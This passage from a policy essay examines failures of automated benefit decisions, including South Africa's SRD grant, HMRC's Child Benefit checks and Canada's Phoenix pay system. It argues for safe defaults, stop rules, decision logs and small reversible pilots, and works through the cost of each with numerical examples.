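The SRD grant began in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and now pays R370 a month. Adults aged 18 to 59 can qualify if their income is no more than R624 a month. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants automatically against government databases and their bank accounts. The system matches data and applies a fixed threshold, so it is automated decision-making but not AI in the narrow sense.

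In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), High Court judge Leonard Twala explained how both checks go wrong. The tax, student-aid and unemployment-insurance databases still list people after their circumstances have changed. The bank check treats any deposit as income, so a woman whose brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine is over the limit and gets nothing that month. SASSA's own reports called this check a blunt instrument.

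The organisations that brought the case cited an October 2021 report by a South African university research unit. It found that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and estimated that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. A footnote in the judgment appears to credit a National Treasury team as co-author, which would mean that the ministry that later defended the checks had helped to write the report. The estimate predates the April 2022 rules, which made the bank check decisive when it conflicted with the databases, so today's rate may be quite different.

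A refused applicant must appeal online within 90 days and may not submit evidence that was not in her application. The application form accepts only the information it asks for, so the woman in the example cannot prove what the R700 was for. According to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, the tribunal checks SASSA's records, bank checks and income databases, and takes 60 to 90 days. She must file a separate appeal for each month that SASSA refused.

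*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the organisations' claim that 99% of appeals fail. The organisations see this as a sign of a broken system, but a manager who saw only that figure could take it as proof that the refusals were sound. The organisations' reading is far more likely, because both sides in court accepted that the databases were unreliable. The Michigan judges, by contrast, could hear from the claimant, and they rejected most of the findings before them.

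Some eligible people cannot apply at all. The organisations estimate that about 14% of those eligible have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*. People who cannot apply leave no record, so an audit of decisions will not find them. To find them, the authority would need a household survey, or staff who ask people at clinics and food banks whether they tried to apply.

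Part of the government's defence was that a wider appeals process would correct wrong refusals, though it conceded that the existing one was too narrow and would have to change. Twala answered that even a wider process would take too long for applicants. In January 2025 he held that the online-only rule, the reliance on the two checks and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. He also ordered SASSA to produce a plan within four months to deal with late payments, because 10% to 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money each month.

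Twala's most serious finding was that the barriers served to keep the number of recipients within the budget. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million. The Treasury denies this purpose and maintains that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud, that bank records are the most reliable evidence of income and that applying online is quicker. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but considered these unreasonable. If he is right about the motive, better monitoring by SASSA would not have helped much, because each wrong refusal also eased pressure on its budget, so someone who is not responsible for the budget has to do the checking.

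Two months later Twala allowed the government to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. In late November the court had still not ruled. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that about eight million people receive the grant and that the government has postponed its policy on longer-term income support until the judgment. Refused applicants still have to appeal online.

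### Limiting the harm

A safe default protects people before anyone detects a fault. The authority keeps paying an existing benefit until an official confirms that it should stop. It delays recovering a debt until the person has had a real chance to reply and any appeal is over. This delay would have prevented Michigan from seizing the tax refunds of people it later cleared. If a check delays a first payment beyond a fixed number of days, the authority could pay a provisional amount.

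A limit on daily volume reduces the number of people a fault can affect before someone notices it. If HMRC had kept to its early pace of at most 450 Child Benefit enquiries a week, it would have reached roughly 5,000 families by the end of October 2025, instead of 23,794. The limit should not exceed what reviewers can handle properly, and the authority should raise it only after checking the results so far.

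A stop rule needs a measure, a threshold, a named owner and a condition for restarting. Suppose that 5% of an authority's decisions to stop a benefit are normally wrong, and that an auditor checks 60 of them at random each week. If the rule is to pause the system at six or more errors, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the first week's sample will trigger a pause about nine times in ten. A threshold of ten errors would cause almost no false alarms, but it would miss the same rise in about six weeks out of ten. The better threshold depends on how disruptive a needless pause would be, which is much easier to discuss calmly before launch.

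The system should have one owner, with a deputy to cover holidays. The owner should be able to pause the system without asking a committee, and should not also be responsible for the savings it is meant to produce. HMRC's Child Benefit checks had no such owner.

Pausing an AI system is practical only if people can do the work by hand, as Amsterdam's caseworkers still could. After several years of automation, an authority may have lost the staff and skill to do so. It can keep some of each by always leaving a random share of cases, perhaps 5%, to officials working without the software. It can also compare their decisions with the software's. But the manual process needs auditing too, since Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

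To repair the damage, the authority has to know whom the fault affected. For each case, its logs should record the data the software used and their date, the program version, the output, the official's decision and any effect on payments. The authority should keep these logs for at least five years, because faults elsewhere have gone unnoticed for that long.

With those logs, the agency can reverse wrong decisions without waiting for people to claim. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. If it had waited for claims and the usual 7% had come forward, it would have corrected about 3,100. HMRC restored some payments automatically, whereas Dutch parents had to apply for recognition as victims. Paying a standard sum for each week without money would compensate people quickly, and those with larger losses could still claim more.

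### One incident, step by step

A hypothetical authority pays a benefit of £100 every Friday. Its data-matching software, which is not AI in the narrow sense, flags about 40 claims a day because the claimant's earnings seem too high. An official reviews each flag while payment continues. If she confirms it, the claimant gets two weeks' notice before the money stops. Reviews are limited to 100 a day, and the head of payments must pause the system if it flags more than 80 claims in a day.

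One payroll company starts to report monthly earnings in a field meant for weekly earnings. The error produces six false flags each working day for three weeks, 90 in all, which is too few for anyone to notice. Reviewers clear most of them after seeing a payslip but wrongly confirm one in ten. By the end of the third week, three families whose notice period has run out have each missed a payment.

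On Monday of the fourth week, other payroll companies make the same change, and the software flags 400 claims, 360 of them because of the fault. Staff review 100 of the flags. About 90 of these are false, and staff wrongly confirm nine of them. The other 300 claims await review while their payments continue. The number of flags has triggered the stop rule, so the head of payments pauses the system on Tuesday morning. Officials go back to checking the changes that claimants and employers report directly.

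Staff use the logs to identify the claims that used data in the new format, including those from the three quiet weeks, and find all 450 false flags. They repay three families, add a standard sum for the distress and withdraw 15 letters. They also delete the marks against the other 432 claimants so that these do not influence officials later. Before restarting the software, they do a shadow run of the corrected version on the same 450 claims and on a normal day's data.

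If payments had stopped as soon as a case was flagged, 90 families would have missed between one and three payments before Monday, and another 360 would have been due to miss theirs that Friday. Over a week, the authority would normally have received about 200 flags unrelated to the fault. If a third of those are right, the pause means it overpays about 67 people by £100 each, or £6,700 in total.

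### What a lenient default costs

Continuing to pay a claimant during a review can harm her. If the review finds after four weeks that she was not entitled to the money, she has an overpayment of £400 and has probably spent it. Repaying £10 a week would take her 40 weeks. Telling her at the start that she may have to repay is fair, but the warning may also frighten an entitled claimant into going without the money.

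One solution is to recover only what the authority paid in the first few weeks, unless the claimant hid or invented facts. The authority would then bear the cost of its own delay and have a reason to hire enough reviewers. This would not answer Justice Black's objection in *Goldberg* that people who commit deliberate fraud rarely repay anything. If there is strong evidence of organised fraud, an official could review the case the same day and stop payment at once. That evidence should concern the individual family and not just the childminding agency it used, as happened in the Dutch affair.

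Leniency costs much more when an authority is deciding whom to pay in the first place. If South Africa were still wrongly rejecting 4.5 million people, paying them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year, on top of roughly R36 billion for the eight million who receive the grant now. Paying all 18.3 million people thought to qualify would cost about R81 billion. The Treasury has warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. That figure must therefore cover more than correcting errors, and the order also requires the government to raise the grant and the income threshold over time.

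These are large sums for a country with heavy debts, and a government may decide that it cannot afford such a broad grant. It could then narrow the eligibility rules openly and defend them in Parliament and in court. Leaving known errors in the checks also saves money, but it does so by denying the grant to whoever happens to be listed in an old database or to have received a deposit that month.

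## When a small, reversible pilot is better than a large launch

The number of people a fault harms before the authority notices it is roughly the number of cases per week, times the share of cases in which the fault harms someone, times the number of weeks before it is noticed. Before launch, the authority can only estimate the share and guess the delay. But it chooses the number of cases, so a weekly cap limits the harm even from a fault nobody foresaw.

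HMRC's cap of 50 Child Benefit enquiries a week at the 2026 restart allows 500 in ten weeks. The first rollout had 23,794 in about three months. At the first rollout's error rate, 500 enquiries would have stopped payments to about 300 entitled families instead of 14,000.

A cap can make a problem take longer to notice, because fewer cases produce fewer complaints. HMRC noticed its problem when thousands of people were calling each week. At the same calling rate, 500 open enquiries would have produced about 65 calls a week, which a busy office might have overlooked. But if HMRC had opened only 50 enquiries a week, it would have taken nine years to open as many as it did in those three months, so the cap would have limited the harm even if the problem had taken much longer to notice.

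A long delay also increases the harm to each person. Suppose 100 families a week wrongly lose their benefit and none gets it back until the authority finds the fault. If that takes ten weeks, 1,000 families miss an average of five weekly payments each, or 5,000 in total. If it takes five weeks, 500 families miss an average of two and a half payments each, or 1,250 in total, so halving the delay prevents three quarters of the missed payments.

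### What a pilot is worth

A pilot costs money and delays the benefits of a good system, so it is not always worthwhile. If a new system had a 70% chance of gaining an authority £5 million and a 30% chance of losing it £20 million, launching at once would lose £2.5 million on average (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5). The authority would do better to abandon the system, but it would then give up the 70% chance of gaining £5 million.

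Now suppose that a pilot on 1% of the cases costs £0.3 million and always reveals whether the system works. If it works, the authority launches it and gains £5 million. If it fails, the authority stops after losing 1% of £20 million, or £0.2 million. The plan is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.3, or about £3.1 million.

Most pilots are less reliable than that. If this one misses the fault half the time, there is a 15% chance that the authority still launches a bad system, and the plan is worth only about £0.2 million. Passing such a pilot raises the probability that the system works from 70% to 82%, and the authority needs at least 80% to break even on a launch. If the pilot missed the fault more than about 53% of the time, abandoning the system without a pilot would be better.

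| Average value of each plan | If failure costs £20 million | If failure costs £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the system | £0 | £0 |
| Launch at once | −£2.5 million | £3.20 million |
| Pilot that always finds the fault | £3.14 million | just under £3.20 million |
| Pilot that misses the fault half the time | £0.17 million | £3.05 million |

When failure costs only £1 million, even the perfect pilot costs more than it saves. Text-message appointment reminders may well be such a case, because an office that sends some on the wrong day can apologise and fix the program.

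The result depends heavily on the cost of failure, which an authority can easily underestimate by leaving out what claimants lose. HMRC's small compensation bill is a poor measure of what families lost through its wrongful suspensions. An authority that counts only its own losses may use the £1 million column when it should use the £20 million one.

### Choices that are hard to undo

Environmental economists have long studied the value of learning before making a commitment. Arrow and Fisher considered investments whose damage cannot be reversed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), using a tract of land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and the owner learns only later whether preserving the land would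 have been worth more.

An owner who waits until she knows the future benefit of preserving the land, B₀, and of developing it, B₁, can choose the better option. On average she gets E[max(B₀, B₁)], where E is the average over all possible outcomes. An owner who decides on averages alone gets max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), which is never larger and usually smaller. The difference is called the option value. In the example above, an authority that learns whether the system works before deciding gets an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0, or £3.5 million. One that decides on averages abandons the system and gets nothing, so the option value is £3.5 million. The perfect pilot provides all of this except its own cost and the small loss when the system fails.

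This result holds even for an owner who cares only about average outcomes. But Fisher shows that keeping the option open is worth nothing if the owner learns nothing in the meantime. The OECD likewise lists the chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In Fisher's model the information arrives with time, but an authority will find few of the faults in software that sits unused for a year. It usually has to run the system on some cases, and then someone has to study the results.

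An authority can switch off software in an afternoon, but it cannot undo an eviction, recall leaked data or easily rehire staff who have left. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, describes a 2022 attack on KRÉTA, Hungary's national school administration platform, which is not an AI system. The attack leaked all the data on the platform, including children's grades, health data and disabilities. A pilot might not have revealed the weakness, but a leak during a pilot in a few schools would have exposed far fewer children.

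Láncos applies a dilemma from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* to public administration. When a technology is new, a government knows too little about its effects to control it sensibly. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Collingridge advised that decisions made in ignorance should be "highly corrigible", meaning easy to correct, and should keep future options open. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling later listed related principles, such as inclusion, incrementalism and reversibility.

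Collingridge's argument applies even when nobody can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which the option-value calculation requires. Nobody at HMRC would have estimated the probability that the Home Office data would suddenly go back five years, but a weekly cap and continued benefit payments would still have helped.

### Phoenix: a launch without its pilot

Canada's Phoenix system calculates the pay of federal employees. It follows fixed rules and is not AI, but it shows how a government can make a launch hard to reverse before it takes place. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected the wider reform to save about C$70 million a year. Most of the savings would come from eliminating about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors. A new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick,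 with 550 posts would replace them.

In 2012 the contractor, IBM, estimated that the software would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

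The executives had planned a pilot in which one department would try Phoenix while the old system kept paying that department's staff. In June 2015 they cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. The defects were a good reason to postpone both the pilot and the launch, but the executives kept the launch date and gave up their chance to check whether the defects had been fixed.

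In February 2016 the consultancy Gartner, hired by another part of the government, recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simpler and running the old and new systems in parallel. The new system, Phoenix, went live in 34 departments and agencies 13 days later. In a January briefing to senior officials, the responsible department had argued that waiting was risky because it lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The reform itself had at least partly caused the shortage of advisers.

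Launching in two waves could still have limited the damage. The auditors later calculated that about 30% of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, when only the first wave was live. The other 67 departments and agencies joined on 21 April, and by April 2017 the share had risen to 51%. The 30% is hard to interpret without the old system's error rate, but it was reason enough to stop and check. The contingency plan helped little because all but one of its scenarios assumed that Phoenix would keep operating while staff solved the problems.

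Centralising the advisers had already caused delays that a pilot would not have fixed. By July 2015, each adviser in Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files instead of the expected 200, yet the executives still assumed that Phoenix would raise this to 400. A pilot that included those advisers would have tested that assumption before the savings and everyone's pay depended on it.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that more than 233,000 pay transactions were overdue in September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. PIPSC (2026), a union representing many federal employees, says the government has spent nearly C$5 billion since 2017 responding to the failures of the Phoenix pay system. That is about 70 times the yearly saving the government had expected.

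The government plans to introduce Phoenix's replacement, Dayforce, in 2027, starting with three departments. One of them is the department responsible for pay, so its staff will be among the first to notice errors. Phoenix will run alongside Dayforce until every department has moved. In January 2026, however, the government shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems. The shorter schedule probably leaves less time to find errors in one group of departments before the next group moves.

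### What a pilot can miss

Even a carefully run pilot can miss a serious fault. If an error affects one case in 1,000, a pilot of 200 cases has only an 18% chance of including at least one affected case. In a rollout to 100,000 people, the same error would affect about 100.

A small pilot can also easily miss a fault that affects one small group. Claimants in Northern Ireland made up about 3.5% of HMRC's first rollout, so a pilot of 200 people would include about seven of them at that rate. Suppose six of those seven were flagged wrongly. Even if 60% of flags were wrong in every group, a sample of seven would contain at least six wrong flags about one time in six, so the authority could not tell whether the group had a particular problem. As in an audit, it needs extra cases, perhaps 100 from each group it is worried about.

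Some faults appear only at certain times. Universal Credit's payday problem occurred when a payday fell on a weekend, which might not happen during a three-week pilot. A system that uses annual tax records may need a pilot that covers the end of the tax year.

A small pilot also puts little strain on an office. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first Child Benefit rollout, nearly one for each enquiry. At that rate, the 2024 pilot would have produced about 80 calls a week, compared with about 3,000 a week in late October 2025. The pilot therefore could not have shown whether HMRC had enough people to answer the phone. An authority can test this separately by estimating how many calls full use would bring and checking that it has enough staff to answer them.

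The staff in a pilot are often better, or better supported, than those who will do the work later. HMRC used experienced investigators in its pilot and temporary staff in its rollout, and the Home Office had specialists inspect every asylum summary only during its pilot. An authority that expects to run a system with temporary staff should also pilot it with them.

Finally, a pilot tests only the process it used. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC changed its checks during the pilot. It began by inviting claimants to telephone interviews, but few attended and it dropped the step. The pilot's main result, that 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, therefore mixes cases from two versions of the process. HMRC made further changes before the rollout, so the result was even less useful for predicting how the final process would perform.

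### Designing the pilot and the expansion

An authority should start with a shadow run, in which the system processes ordinary cases but nobody acts on its flags. This lets the authority learn how many people the system flags and how often it is right about each group. To find out whether claimants understand the letters and whether staff question the flags, the authority has to use the system live, and payments should continue during any check.

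The live pilot needs a comparison group. The authority can randomly assign half of the cases to the new system and half to the old process. Without a comparison group, it cannot tell whether a change in the results came from the software or from a change in who was applying, as Amsterdam discovered. At 50 cases a week, a ten-week pilot has 250 cases in each group. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points, such as 30% of decisions being wrong under the old process and 42% under the new one. Detecting a smaller difference takes a longer pilot.

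The authority should publish its criteria for success before the pilot starts. These criteria should cover both savings and effects on claimants. Before its pilot had finished, HMRC obtained money to recruit staff for the rollout on the basis of interim results, which would have made a disappointing final result awkward for those involved.

Someone outside the project should judge a pilot's results. The Auditor General of Canada describes a supposedly independent review that found Phoenix ready to launch. The executives in charge of Phoenix had approved the list of interviewees, which included only project staff. The review also found untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks.

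The authority must be able to stop the pilot in practice, so it should keep the staff, records and software of the old process until the new one has passed its last stage. This postpones part of the savings. A business case that depends on the old staff leaving before the pilot ends assumes that the pilot will succeed.

If the pilot succeeds, the authority can raise the weekly limit in stages. The table gives an invented plan for a system that will eventually handle 2,000 cases a week. The last column shows the result of the exposure formula for a fault that harms one person in five and goes unnoticed for four weeks.

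| Stage | Live cases per week | People harmed before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 50 | 40 |
| First expansion | 200 | 160 |
| Second expansion | 800 | 640 |
| Full use | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Each stage must last long enough for mistakes to become visible. HMRC gave claimants a month to reply, but from mid-September to late October 2025 it increased the number of new enquiries every week. In the week beginning 15 September it opened 1,438, more than five times as many as the week before. It opened over 10,000 more in the next three weeks, before the first of those 1,438 families reached their deadline. A stage should last at least as long as the claimant's deadline plus the time staff need to review the replies.

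Working through cases gradually also means that any not yet reached can be handled under a corrected process. When HMRC stopped, it had about 14,700 more matches that it had not yet turned into enquiries. It put these off until the 2026 restart, when it no longer stopped payments first.

After each material change, the authority should go back to a small number of cases. A change is material if it could affect whom the system selects, who checks the result, what the claimant has to do or when a payment stops. All three changes between HMRC's pilot and its rollout were material by this test. Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter is not material, and staff would soon ignore a rule that required a new pilot for it.

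### Objections to starting small

Pilots can delay useful work, which is a serious drawback if the cap stays low for long. At 50 Child Benefit enquiries a week, HMRC would open 2,600 in a year. If half found an ineligible claimant and each of those saved HMRC about £6,300, as in the first rollout, the gross savings would be around £8 million. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million despite its problems, so HMRC was right to plan for more than 50 a week eventually.

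But HMRC's large launch did not produce the benefits on time either. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, according to the National Audit Office, but it opened no new enquiries for four months while it dealt with the consequences. A ten-week pilot of the changed process followed by gradual expansion might have saved as much with far less harm, though nobody can know.

In the invented example with a £20 million loss, the perfect pilot is better than abandoning the system even if the delay costs up to 90% of the £5 million gain. The pilot that misses half the faults stops being worthwhile once the delay costs about 5% of that gain. An authority that is short of time should therefore use it to make the pilot better at finding faults.

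In an emergency, waiting can be worse than a faulty launch. When South Africa introduced its SRD grant, many people had suddenly lost their incomes, and a ten-week pilot would have left most of them with nothing. In such a case, an authority can automate approvals immediately and limit automated refusals until it has tested them. Some money would go to people who do not qualify, but a government may reasonably accept that for a few months.

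Another objection is that a pilot treats people in the same position differently. Two neighbours might apply on the same day, and only one would face the new check. Random selection at least gives them the same chance of facing it. It is also fairer and gives better evidence than testing a system on everyone in one region, as Medicare's WISeR trial does. The difference in treatment is easier to justify if it is temporary and the authority compensates people whom the new system wrongly harms. If the system offers a benefit, such as faster payment, people outside the pilot have a fair complaint, and the authority should extend the system to them as soon as the evidence allows.

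A harder problem is that people who depend on a benefit cannot realistically refuse to take part. Applicants had the right to opt out of Amsterdam's pilot, but nobody did. A large launch exposes more people who cannot refuse, so this is a poor reason to skip the pilot, but the pilot should expose people to as little harm as possible.

HMRC's 2024 pilot fell short of that standard. It stopped payments to 1,411 entitled families, although HMRC could have tested the accuracy of the travel data while still paying everyone. Assuming two children each and current rates, five more weeks of Child Benefit for the 2,245 ineligible claimants would have cost about £500,000, or about 3% of what HMRC thought the pilot had saved. An ethics committee that included benefit recipients might have asked HMRC to keep paying.

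Pilots can also become permanent without a proper decision. Staff get used to the new system, the old team shrinks and each extension seems too minor to argue about. The authority can prevent this by setting an end date after which the old process automatically resumes unless a named official publishes the results and approves the next stage. That official must be free to refuse. A deadline like the United Arab Emirates' two-year target for AI agents makes refusing harder, because a ministry that stops a failing pilot falls behind the target.
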